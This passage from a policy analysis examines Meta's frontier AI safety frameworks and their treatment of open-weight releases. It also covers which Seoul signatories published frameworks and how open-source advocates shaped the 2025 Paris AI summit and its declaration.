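| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to complete one | Does not release the model, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
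| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases the model, with protections that depend on the tests and the form of release |

The appendix's test for the critical level is whether a model uniquely enables a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". That standard is demanding, because a model doesn't meet it if a second model has the same ability.

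A critical rating was also provisional. If a model met the test, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between the scenario and the disaster, such as access to a laboratory. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and assess the model again, and the model's rating could then drop to high. There is a good argument for this, since someone with correct instructions for a weapon still has to build it. But it also allowed Meta to add a harder test after a model had met the first one.

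Meta set no numerical threshold between high and moderate risk. In a footnote, it conceded that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust" to measure uplift definitively. Experts, including outsiders where appropriate, would judge whether the uplift was significant, and senior managers would approve the final assessment. Below the critical level, Meta would also consider a model's benefits. The admission was fair, because nobody had a reliable measure in early 2025. But without one, the decision to publish or withhold weights rested on the judgement of executives at a company that wanted to publish.

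How Meta planned to release a model could change the model's risk level. Meta's examples of protections included fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking users in certain places and releasing a model in stages. Filters and location blocks only work while Meta runs the model on its own servers. The same model could therefore be moderate risk as an online service and high risk as a download, so an honest application of the framework should have been stricter with open weights.

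### A model no more dangerous than its rivals

In an invented example, Meta has trained a new model, and another company has already published the weights of one that is just as helpful to an attacker. Meta asks three groups of 50 untrained volunteers to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Five people succeed in the group using textbooks and the internet, 20 in the group using the rival's model, and 20 in the group using Meta's.

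Under Meta's 2025 framework, the comparison group in an uplift study may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Meta would therefore count 20 successes in each group and find no uplift, a result that points to the moderate level and release. Its model also would not uniquely enable anything, because the volunteers could do as well with the rival's. If the rival's model had already made the whole disaster achievable at the scale and cost described, it might not count as net new, and Meta could drop it from the framework.

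If Meta had finished first, the comparison would be between 20 successes and five, which could well put the same model at the high level and keep it private. If the rival later published a model that helped 30 volunteers succeed, Meta's next model could do the same and still show no uplift. Meta's own earlier releases also count as existing models, so each one can make the next easier to justify.

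Meta's approach is defensible for a single release, because withholding the model would not protect anyone from help that a rival already offers freely. Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk rests on the same reasoning. But a series of releases that each add a little risk can still greatly increase the total. Meta's definition also does not distinguish existing models that anyone can download from closed ones that usually refuse dangerous requests.

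None of this shows that Meta would have released the model. Its managers could still have decided the total risk was too high, but the definitions gave them no reason to.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) contains a similar exemption. It requires encrypting unreleased weights and limiting staff access to them, except for models weaker than an open-weight model already on the market. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. It is harder to justify for a decision to publish, because another capable model may give attackers a cheaper or more convenient option.

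### Objections to the 2025 framework

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Meta's threshold for cyber outcomes "very high" and found the protections, as far as Meta described them, unpromising. It also criticized the promises as very general, as it did those in OpenAI's policy.

The objection about cyber attacks looks stronger now than it did in early 2025. Meta's first cyber outcome required a model to break into a fully patched network protected by the best security practices. Kimi K3's ability to attack small, poorly defended networks would not have met that requirement, although most small businesses do not follow those practices.

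In the framework, Meta defended continuing to release weights despite these risks. It argued that open release lets outsiders assess a model, which helps Meta improve its own risk estimates and advances evaluation methods generally. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later made a broader political case in *The Future is for Everyone*. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe.

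The first argument is sound, but it applies after release, when Meta can act on what outsiders find only in its next model. Zuckerberg's argument is a reason to accept some risk in order to distribute power more widely. It does not help decide how much uplift is too much, a question the framework left to Meta's managers.

### What changed in version 2

Meta replaced the policy on 7 April 2026. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* records that the response to a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The substance changed less than these headings suggest. The 2025 text already allowed Meta to resume development or release a model once protections had reduced the risk, and version 2 still requires Meta to put protections in place and check that they work before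 it deploys a high-risk model.

Other changes made the policy stricter, especially for a company that releases weights. Meta now considers an outcome net new if nobody can achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a disaster stays on the list even if a rival's model already makes it possible. The main test also no longer requires a model to be indispensable to a threat scenario. A model reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome, so several models can meet the test for the same scenario.

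The invented model, which helped as many volunteers as its rival's did, would probably get a different result:

| Question | 2025 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the disaster still count once a rival's model makes it possible? | Perhaps not | Yes |
| What is the main test? | Whether the scenario depends on this particular model, or the model adds significant uplift | Whether the model is a material factor |
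| What level does the model reach? | Probably moderate | Probably high, before protections |
| Can Meta publish the weights? | Yes | Only if the protections reduce the risk to moderate |

Version 2 keeps one part of the old baseline: it still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who can use existing AI models. A study designed that way would again find 20 successes in each group, even though the new criteria point to a comparison with a world without those models. Meta could resolve the conflict by running both comparisons.

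The new definition of frontier AI closes another gap. The introduction to the 2025 framework covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its appendix covered only those that exceed them. Under the appendix's definition, Meta could have kept publishing models just behind its competitors' best without ever applying the framework. Version 2 covers a model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models. It also covers a model at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without protections. The third criterion is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta can no longer assume that a model it publishes is exempt because it keeps a better one closed.

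In version 2, Meta also commits to considering attackers who can fine-tune its open-weight models, and to training these models further in dangerous fields itself to estimate how capable they could become. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss. If Meta publishes the weights of a model that it previously offered only as a service, it must promptly update its published risk report.

The cyber outcomes also became easier to reach. The first now covers attacks on networks with security *typical* for their kind, if the attack causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle. A model that does better is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it before testing it on harder tasks. The model then counts as high if, for example,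 it can break through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

Meta's example standard for biological safeguards uses BioTIER, a set of questions about information useful for biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a typical range of jailbreaks. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60 per cent of the questions under a jailbreak, though Meta says it may demand more in some cases. Such a score is also of little use for judging an open-weight model, because anyone can train the refusals away.

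Meta's policy now makes the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk responsible for assigning risk levels and approving deployment. They are easier to hold to account than the unspecified leadership team of 2025. But the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the effort to build the models, so he has to judge whether his own products are safe enough to launch. Meta also promises to protect employees who report breaches.

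Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version of the company's framework "more rigorous" and emphasised that its standards apply to open and closed models alike. The new version is more detailed but less committed to openness. In the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", but the corresponding passage in version 2 omits this statement.

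### From a closed Muse Spark to an open one

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that layered protections had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release the model in Meta's AI assistant. In July the company gave outside programmers access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, but still ran it on its own servers.

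Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how the company applied the policy. Without protections, the model reached the high risk level in chemistry and biology, and Meta could not rule out the same in hacking. Meta rated the risk that remained with protections as moderate or lower in all three fields. It rated the risk of people losing control of the model, a category added in version 2 of the policy, as moderate or lower even without protections.

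Muse Spark 1.1's hacking results could leave a developer unsure whether the model was dangerous. It solved 92.9 per cent of the puzzles in Cybench, a common test, on its first attempt. But on ExploitGym, a test of developing working attacks, it scored 0.8 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta treated Muse Spark 1.1 as potentially dangerous and added protections, as a cautious reading of its policy required.

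Those protections included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which worked well in Meta's tests. The model's refusal score on BioTIER was 97.7 per cent, compared with 69.2 for GPT-5.5. But Meta also relied on deterring persistent abusers and studying patterns in users' activity over time, which nobody can do when the model runs on a stranger's computer.

In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta reported that the model had met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name the company had given such a policy. In the announcement, Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

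The closed Muse Spark 1.1 had needed protections to get below the high level, so it is unclear how an open version could qualify. The open model might know less about dangerous subjects, because Meta filters some of its training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering can survive a good deal of retraining. Its extra safety training might be unusually hard to remove, which would be surprising given the results for other models. Or Meta might have changed the thresholds along with the name. The announcement does not indicate which explanation is correct, although they have very different implications for safety. Under version 2, a report on the open release would have to cover people who retrain the model, and those results would be the best evidence of whether the policy restrains Meta when it wants to publish a model.

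### Who else published a framework

The other signatories' records are mixed. The archived December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published frameworks. The table divides the 20 signatories by whether they had released the weights of a recent language model before signing.

| Signatories | Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
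|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with open-weight models | 7: Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 1: IBM | 5: 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| 7 without | 5: Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, Naver, OpenAI | 1: Samsung | 1: Inflection |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance rules but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. METR considered Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* sufficient to include the company among the 12.

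Companies with open-weight models were somewhat less likely to have published a framework, but there are too few of them to show that openness was the reason. Several of the seven that published one, including Google and Microsoft, earn their money mainly from closed services. Location seems to matter at least as much. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, while every American company with open-weight models did except IBM. Yet G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and both release weights, and only G42 published a framework.

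METR recorded which documents existed, but not why companies hadn't published the missing ones. MiniMax and 01.AI had a partial excuse because they joined three days before the Paris summit, too late to write a serious policy by then. But Nvidia joined the same day and had published one by December. The companies had promised to publish a framework, so having models that trailed the frontier would not explain why a company still had none ten months after the deadline, though it could explain why the company had nothing to test under one.

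Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since moved furthest. In 2026 it worked with Concordia AI on Tse and colleagues' risk-management framework for open-weight models, a substantial contribution from a company that METR had listed as having published nothing. But this work is not a promise to withhold a particular model, and the weak safeguards of Z.AI's own GLM-5.2 showed how much such a promise would matter.

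### How outsiders graded the companies

A December 2025 study scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was about 18 per cent. The 12 included Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so weak frameworks were a problem across the industry, not only among companies that release weights. The study scored what companies wrote, so it is poor evidence of how carefully they tested their models. It also left out the companies that had broken the promise most completely by publishing no framework.

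The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades the companies more broadly. In its July 2026 index, Meta received a D+ and Mistral an F, the lowest result of all. Some of the index's indicators suit closed models, so Mistral would lose points on those however careful it was. But xAI, which sells access to its main models through its own service, also failed, so keeping models closed did not guarantee a pass. Any developer can adopt a framework and publish test results, and Meta's better grade suggests that a company can release weights and still do more than Mistral did.

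### The European code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, another set of voluntary commitments that the same companies could accept or refuse. The code offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Mistral signed it and Meta refused, which suggests that open-weight developers were not united in objecting to safety rules as such.

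Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act. Meta's objection was not mainly about openness, and neither company could expect openness to exempt its strongest models. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that exemption does not cover frontier models.

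Meta published a framework, as it had promised in Seoul, but then turned down the European code. Mistral accepted the code without having published a framework, though it may have prepared one for regulators since. METR's sample policy, which uses the code's term "systemic risk", provides for public summaries only "as necessary", so a company could satisfy European officials with a document that the public never sees.

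## How open-source advocates gained a part in organising the Paris summit

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the French officials preparing the summit had publicly supported openness long before. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had signed the joint statement that Mozilla published the day before the Bletchley summit. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and Bruno Sportisse of INRIA, the national research institute for computer science, also signed it. Arthur Mensch, Charles Gorintin and Cédric O, a former digital minister, signed for Mistral.

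Barrot had become foreign minister by the time of the summit. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, his ministry coordinated other French ministries' contributions, while Bouverot and five "thematic envoys" ran the groups that prepared the programme. Advocates of openness therefore had little need to persuade the organisers from outside.

### The French AI commission

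Bouverot was already advising the French government on AI when she signed. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the statement appeared, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed a commission to propose changes to the national AI strategy. Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired the commission, which had 13 other members.

Three of the commission's 15 members had ties to Meta or Mistral. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and Mensch ran Mistral. The prime minister's press release, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), describes the third, O, only as a consultant and former minister, but by the end of October he had signed Mozilla's joint statement as a member of Mistral. Joëlle Barral of Google also sat on the commission, along with a law professor, a trade unionist and the head of the software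 company Dassault Systèmes. At least four members signed the joint statement: Bouverot, LeCun, Mensch and O.

The commission delivered its report in March 2024. In the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), it concluded that open models "do not pose any significant additional risk compared with closed models". It gave several reasons:

- RAND's trial on biological attacks had found no significant benefit from language models.
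- People can get around some of the safeguards on closed models.
- Open models make disinformation cheaper, by 70 per cent in one estimate, and sexual images of people who have not consented easier to produce. But such models were already all over the internet, so restricting new ones would not reduce the harm.

The argument about images is weaker than it looks. New restrictions would achieve little because nobody could recall the earlier releases, but the inability to recall releases was the critics' main complaint about open weights. The commission's chapter on open models does not discuss recall. Kapoor and colleagues had reached the opposite view of open image models a few weeks earlier.

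The commission gave catastrophic risk a low priority but did not rule it out. It wrote that no AI yet surpassed people at every task, "let alone" threatened humanity's existence. It called these prospects hypothetical and said they could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach". But it also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, and it said people should prepare for AI smarter than themselves, which it expected to arrive gradually.

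The commission was more worried about market power. One American company had 80 per cent of the world market for designing the graphics chips used in AI, and three American companies took 80 per cent of the growth in French spending on cloud computing. The commission saw an open ecosystem as one remedy, for the sake of both competition and sovereignty. It did not oppose closed models and expected them to coexist with open ones. Its fourth recommendation was a strategy to support open AI internationally, including outsiders' ability to inspect and evaluate models. In the budget table, that recommendation costs nothing over five years, compared with €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry.

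### From the commission's report to the summit's programme

The commission also proposed that France's upcoming summit should found a World AI Organization and advance cooperation in four other areas. These five proposals closely match the five official tracks in the press kit.

| Commission's proposal, March 2024 | Summit track | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Give developing countries access to computing power | Public Interest AI | The track grew to include shared data, open models and open-source tools |
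| Support innovation and an open ecosystem, with international funding for shared data | Innovation and Culture | The title no longer referred to openness, and copyright became a major subject |
| Assess AI's effects on employment | Future of Work | Little change |
| Bring countries' safety standards and evaluation methods closer together | Trust in AI | The track added "open, universally accessible technical solutions" |
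| Found a World AI Organization | Global Governance of AI | France gave up the idea of a single body and sought to coordinate existing ones |

The commission had separately proposed a fund for public-interest AI that would spend about €500 million a year on projects such as free and open-source AI services. The foundation that France prepared for the summit probably grew out of this proposal. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale five days before the summit opened, the committee's chairman put the planned foundation's budget at €2.5 billion over five years, the same annual amount (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Martin Tisné, who had sat on the commission, became the envoy for the Public Interest AI track. When the foundation launched, Current AI (2025) listed the French government among its core partners and offered journalists interviews with Tisné.

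By March 2024, a commission that included Mensch and LeCun had sketched the summit's programme, and support for open AI was part of it. Mozilla's best-known contributions to the preparations came at least eight months later.

### The Columbia Convening

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought AI researchers and developers to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The organisers scheduled it for the day before government safety institutes from several countries were due to meet in the same city. It was the second event in a series that *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) traced back to the joint statement, which Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated. Camille François of Columbia was the statement's first signatory.

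Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* says the summit co-sponsored the event and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks. More than 45 people took part. Twelve of them had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper, including Marie Pellat of Mistral, Joseph Spisak of Meta, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind. Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated AI policy for the French government, also attended.

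The participants produced "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety", which has five parts:

1. *Definitions of harm.* Companies tend to define harm narrowly. The participants wanted definitions that also covered effects on society, such as unfair decisions about welfare benefits, and the use of AI in war.
2. *Safety tools for open models.* Developers needed standard tests and freely available data, and help in finding the tools that already existed.
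3. *Content classifiers.* These are separate programs that check text or images for harmful material. Developers had no open, standard way to compare them, and many worked poorly outside Western languages.
4. *Agents.* An AI agent that books travel or edits software can take several steps that are harmless individually but harmful in combination, and content filters are poorly suited to catching this.
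5. *Public participation.* The people whom an AI system affects should help to decide what counts as safe.

Much of this agenda addresses a real gap, since good open classifiers would let a company that downloads a model build its own filters. But they would do little to prevent the misuse that critics of open release feared most, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not install a classifier. Mozilla's account of the discussions does not mention that users can remove a model's safeguards.

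The day before the event, François and colleagues announced that its conclusions would "directly shape the agenda and actions for the Summit". The main tracks were already settled, as the group preparing the Public Interest AI track had been meeting since June. The event could still have influenced the tracks' content, and some of its ideas appear in the press kit's promises of open technical tools for safety and shared resources for citizen participation. AI agents do not appear in the press kit, and military use appears only in a long list of questions about governance.

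The closest match is ROOST, which provides open-source safety tools of the kind the San Francisco participants had asked for. It launched in Paris with $30 million, according to OpenUK. But the launch came less than three months after the convening, and ROOST's founders had probably begun raising the money before the convening. The event may have helped promote a project already under way.

Official status is also weak evidence of influence. The convening was part of the "Road to the Summit", a series of about 100 events worldwide, and any interested organisation could propose one. But co-sponsorship and a minister's speech suggest that the French government took this event more seriously than most.

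### The Paris workshop and the steering committee

A smaller workshop, also part of the official series, followed in December at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. The hosts were Mozilla, Columbia's institute, the ENS and Fondation Abeona, which is concerned with AI's effects on society. Bouverot chaired the board of the ENS and had co-founded Abeona in 2017, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. Two of the four hosts therefore had ties to Bouverot, the official organising the summit, so it is hard to treat the workshop as outside pressure on her.

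Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* lists 14 participants, including officials from France's competition and telecoms regulators, but nobody from Mistral or Meta. The participants recommended that governments support a wider range of AI developers, give smaller organisations access to data and computing power, treat openness as central to public-interest AI, and make it an explicit goal of EU policy. Some worried that policymakers saw "open source" as an ideological position. Because the summit already had a track on public-interest AI, some suggested using the phrase "public-interest AI", which they thought would appeal to more people. The advocates were adapting their message to the French programme here, so at least some of the influence went from the summit to them.

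Mozilla's most direct access to the organisers was through its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, who had also signed the joint statement and who sat on the summit's steering committee. The committee included some 40 countries and international institutions, along with representatives of companies, universities and civil society. It met five times to give general guidance to the groups preparing the five tracks. As one member among many, Baker could make her views heard but could not control the result. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, written as the summit closed, she welcomed a "major shift" since Bletchley, where open-source AI had been "framed as a risk". She did not say what she had proposed in the committee or whether the others had agreed to it.

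Some of the French organisers kept their influence after the summit. Bouverot was still the president's envoy for AI in 2026, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. She also became co-chair of a national advisory council, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, with Guillaume Poupard, who had been the summit's envoy for trust in AI.

### Why France chose this agenda

What advocates argued can explain some details of the programme better than its overall direction. France supported openness before the joint statement. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis published seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024) noted that Macron had promoted open AI since at least 2018. French governments had treated open-source software as a foundation of national sovereignty for at least a decade. Barrot and Bouverot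 may have signed Mozilla's letter because it agreed with existing French policy.

France also had a company to promote. Soon after Bletchley, Michael Frank predicted in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that France would take a larger role in AI governance, partly because Mistral, a French company that published its models, could become a world leader. He noted that Britain had been largely free to choose an agenda that suited its national goals, and that South Korea and France would soon be able to do the same. His forecast did not depend on anyone lobbying the French government.

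Bouverot herself gave economic reasons, telling the parliamentary hearing that the summit was meant to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Faced with American and Chinese advances, she said, "we are betting on open source and our talents". She called the summit an occasion to promote French companies, and named Mistral, the research laboratory Kyutai and Hugging Face as examples of the open approach. She cited DeepSeek's R1, released two weeks earlier, as proof that openness gave newcomers a cheaper way to compete. But she said that R1 could give slanted answers on political questions and that France should develop its own solutions.

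Mistral's interests cannot fully explain the policy, which was older than the company. A fund for open data and models would also help Mistral's competitors. The press kit counts Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the successes of French AI because Meta did some of the work in France.

Pouget emphasised a diplomatic motive and saw France's vision as at least partly a response to American and British efforts to treat AI as a security problem. He read the commission's report as suggesting that talk of extreme risk served to justify rules that would protect the dominant American companies. One such rule required American cloud providers to tell their government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission wrote that arguments about existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, and that France had also drawn attention to AI's benefits. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*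 reports that Bouverot later defended dropping "safety" from the Paris summit's title by saying that the word "has a tendency to focus on the risks". South Korea had already dropped it from the title of the Seoul meeting.

Pouget thought that openness would appeal to the many countries whose greatest fear was missing out on AI. But he warned that France would have to show that it was not just protecting its own companies, and that denying the risks would antagonise its allies. He advised France to offer its own plan for dealing with the risks.

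The industrial and diplomatic explanations are hard to separate, because a country trying to catch up with American companies has good reason to oppose rules that favour those companies. Together they probably explain why France wanted openness on the agenda. The advocates supplied some of the content, a network of experts, and an argument that openness and safety were compatible, which was useful to a government accused of abandoning safety.

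Documents from the preparations could test this account. The case for persuasion would be much stronger if the working groups' drafts changed after the November convening in ways that followed its research agenda. Minutes of the steering committee would show whether Baker obtained anything that French officials had not already planned. The commission's members, who included Mensch and LeCun, met almost weekly and described their report as a "majority consensus", so it would also help to know who drafted its chapter on open models and whether anyone objected.

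France's later choices could help show which of the other two motives mattered more. If the government mainly wanted to help Mistral, its enthusiasm for open weights should fade when the company keeps its best models private. If it mainly wanted an alternative to American dominance, it should keep supporting open models from other countries, even when they take customers from Mistral.

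## What the Paris and Delhi summits agreed about openness

At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments included support for open AI models in their joint statement. A year later in Delhi, a larger group of governments agreed on a weaker sentence about open-source applications. Neither text is binding, and neither resolves the dispute at Bletchley over whether some models are too dangerous for their developers to publish the weights.

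### The wording of the Paris statement

In the first of the Paris text's six numbered paragraphs, the signatories name science, solutions and policy standards as the principles behind their actions (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They describe the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

This phrase commits the signatories to little. They do not define an open model, so the term could cover both a Llama model with a restrictive licence and a model released with all its data and code. The reference to countries' frameworks, presumably their laws and policies, leaves each government free to decide what developers may release, so a country could forbid the publication of certain weights without contradicting the statement.

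The signatories mention openness three more times. They call the summit's approach "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive", which refers to who takes part in discussions, not who holds the weights. They list openness among the things a new public-interest initiative will support. One of their six priorities is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and another is to avoid market concentration, a long-standing concern of open-source advocates.

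In their list of adjectives, the signatories treat openness and safety as qualities that AI can have together. They do not explain what they would do if the two conflicted, as critics of open release had argued they could in the most capable models.

The Paris summit's statement uses the word "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and "safe" twice. The signatories write that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation on safety. Some press reports wrongly claimed that the statement never mentions safety, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observed that AI safety seemed to be missing from the summit's official texts.

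But the statement contains almost nothing specific about safety. The signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but do not promise to check whether companies have kept them. They promise to keep addressing only one danger, the risk to "information integrity". They do not mention biological weapons or cyber attacks, the dangers at the centre of the argument over open weights.

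### The draft and the signatories

Three days before the summit opened, EU officials circulated a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It already contained all four of the final text's references to openness, word for word. The main difference is that in the draft the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final version they only take note of discussions in international forums.

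A group with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations produced that mapping. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and looked at safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. The late edit therefore removed a reference to work that partly concerned safety, though there is no evidence that safety was the reason.

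The draft also shows that the speeches in Paris came too late to have influenced the phrase about open models. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January, came early enough, but only a draft from before that date could show whether it changed the wording.

The Canadian copy of the official signatory list names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, but no companies. It does not support Fortune's report that Hugging Face was the only company to sign the statement. Hugging Face publicly supported Current AI, the foundation launched at the same summit, which might explain the confusion.

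China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for reasons unrelated to the wording on openness. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The support for open models seems to have been uncontroversial, probably because it required little of anyone.

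### What Current AI and ROOST received

The organisations launched in Paris did more for openness than the statement did. The largest was Current AI, which started with $400 million from the French government, other governments, foundations and companies. MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists its three areas of work as access to data, openness and accountability. Under openness, Current AI planned to promote open standards and tools that keep AI "accessible, adaptable, and inclusive".

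This programme can help people who build on open models, but it does not require anyone to publish the weights of a powerful model. Google, whose best models are closed, was among the core partners. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Fidji Simo, who sat on OpenAI's board, all signed an open letter from business leaders supporting Current AI. Companies on both sides of the dispute could back public datasets and auditing tools without settling their disagreement about publishing weights.

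The $400 million was also well below the €2.5 billion over five years that French parliamentarians had heard about the week before, although Mitchell Baker of Mozilla described it as an initial sum. At the same summit, France announced €109 billion of investment in AI, nearly 300 times as much. The gap suggests that the summit was mainly about investment, although the two figures are not directly comparable because data centres cost far more than datasets.

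Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025) welcomed Current AI but warned that philanthropy "is not a business model" for something that might become public infrastructure. Creative Commons, a non-profit known for its standard licences for sharing creative work, wanted governments themselves to invest in publicly accessible AI.

It also traces ROOST, the provider of open-source safety tools, to a conversation at an earlier summit about the lack of good open software for "trust and safety", the industry's term for keeping harmful material and behaviour off online services. This supports the view that ROOST was under way before Mozilla's San Francisco convening in November 2024. ROOST's tools were meant to let anyone check a dataset before training a model on it. They could also help remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models if they were adapted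 to look for it.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich called ROOST the summit's bright spot because it combined openness with safety. Camille François, the first signatory of Mozilla's joint statement, led ROOST. It is the clearest practical result of the statement's claim that openness can serve safety, though it only helps developers who want safeguards and cannot restrain users who reject them.

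### Open source on the Paris stage

Some prominent politicians at the Paris summit endorsed open source by name. Mozilla reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, called for open-source AI systems to increase trust and transparency and reduce bias. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented collaborative, open-source solutions as part of a distinctive European approach. Creative Commons noted that many of the major speeches mentioned "open source", but that people still disagreed about what such terms meant.

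The companies known for open weights had less to say about safety than in 2023. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports that Mensch urged Europe and the rest of the world to "actually adopt the technology faster". Shortly before, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the biggest risk could be missing out. So the best-known European advocate of open weights and the head of a largely closed developer made much the same point. Mensch probably influenced the summit more through his earlier work on the French AI commission. Hugging Face's support for Current AI contributed more directly to openness than Mensch's speech did.

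Reich named three causes for the summit's turn from risk to opportunity: France's ambitions for its own industry, an open-source movement that had successfully steered discussion away from closed systems, and DeepSeek's R1, whose arrival he compared to a flash flood. The first two had been influencing the programme for months, so R1 cannot explain why France chose to promote openness. But it gave French officials and open-source advocates a striking new example of a cheap, competitive open-weight model.

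R1 also made openness harder to separate from rivalry between countries. The Associated Press noted in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) that China promoted open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits worldwide. Meanwhile, members of the US Congress wanted to limit the use of DeepSeek on security grounds. An American or European official could therefore welcome R1 as evidence for open models and still want people to use a different model.

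Reich also argued that R1's success disproved the idea that safety advocacy merely protects large companies. R1 did show that the leading developers had not shut out competition. But a company that has just discovered how cheaply a rival can catch up has more reason to want protective rules. R1 is therefore poor evidence about the motives of people who ask for regulation, and their proposals have to be judged on their merits.

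### What safety lost

Safety was the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, but in Paris it was only part of one of five tracks, Trust in AI. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet.

Campos and Touzet pointed to a more concrete loss: the programme included no follow-up on the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks. CSIS found that many signatories had published a framework but none presented it at the event. The signatories instead used the stage to talk about innovation and new products.

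This mattered for companies on both sides of the openness dispute. Meta had published its framework a week earlier, and participants in an official session could have asked how it would apply its thresholds to weights it could never recall. Mistral had not published a framework, yet its chief executive spoke from the summit's stage. The Seoul commitments contained no penalties, so when France chose not to hold a public discussion in front of other governments and companies, it gave up about the strongest pressure available.

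The *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the summit, also received less attention than its scientists might have expected. Campos and Touzet complained that the organisers had sidelined it, though its chair, Yoshua Bengio, discussed the findings at many side events. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who also attended side events, found that AI safety research was becoming deeper, more diverse and more focused on harms that were already happening. Most of the detailed discussion of safety in Paris took place away from the officials who could act on it.

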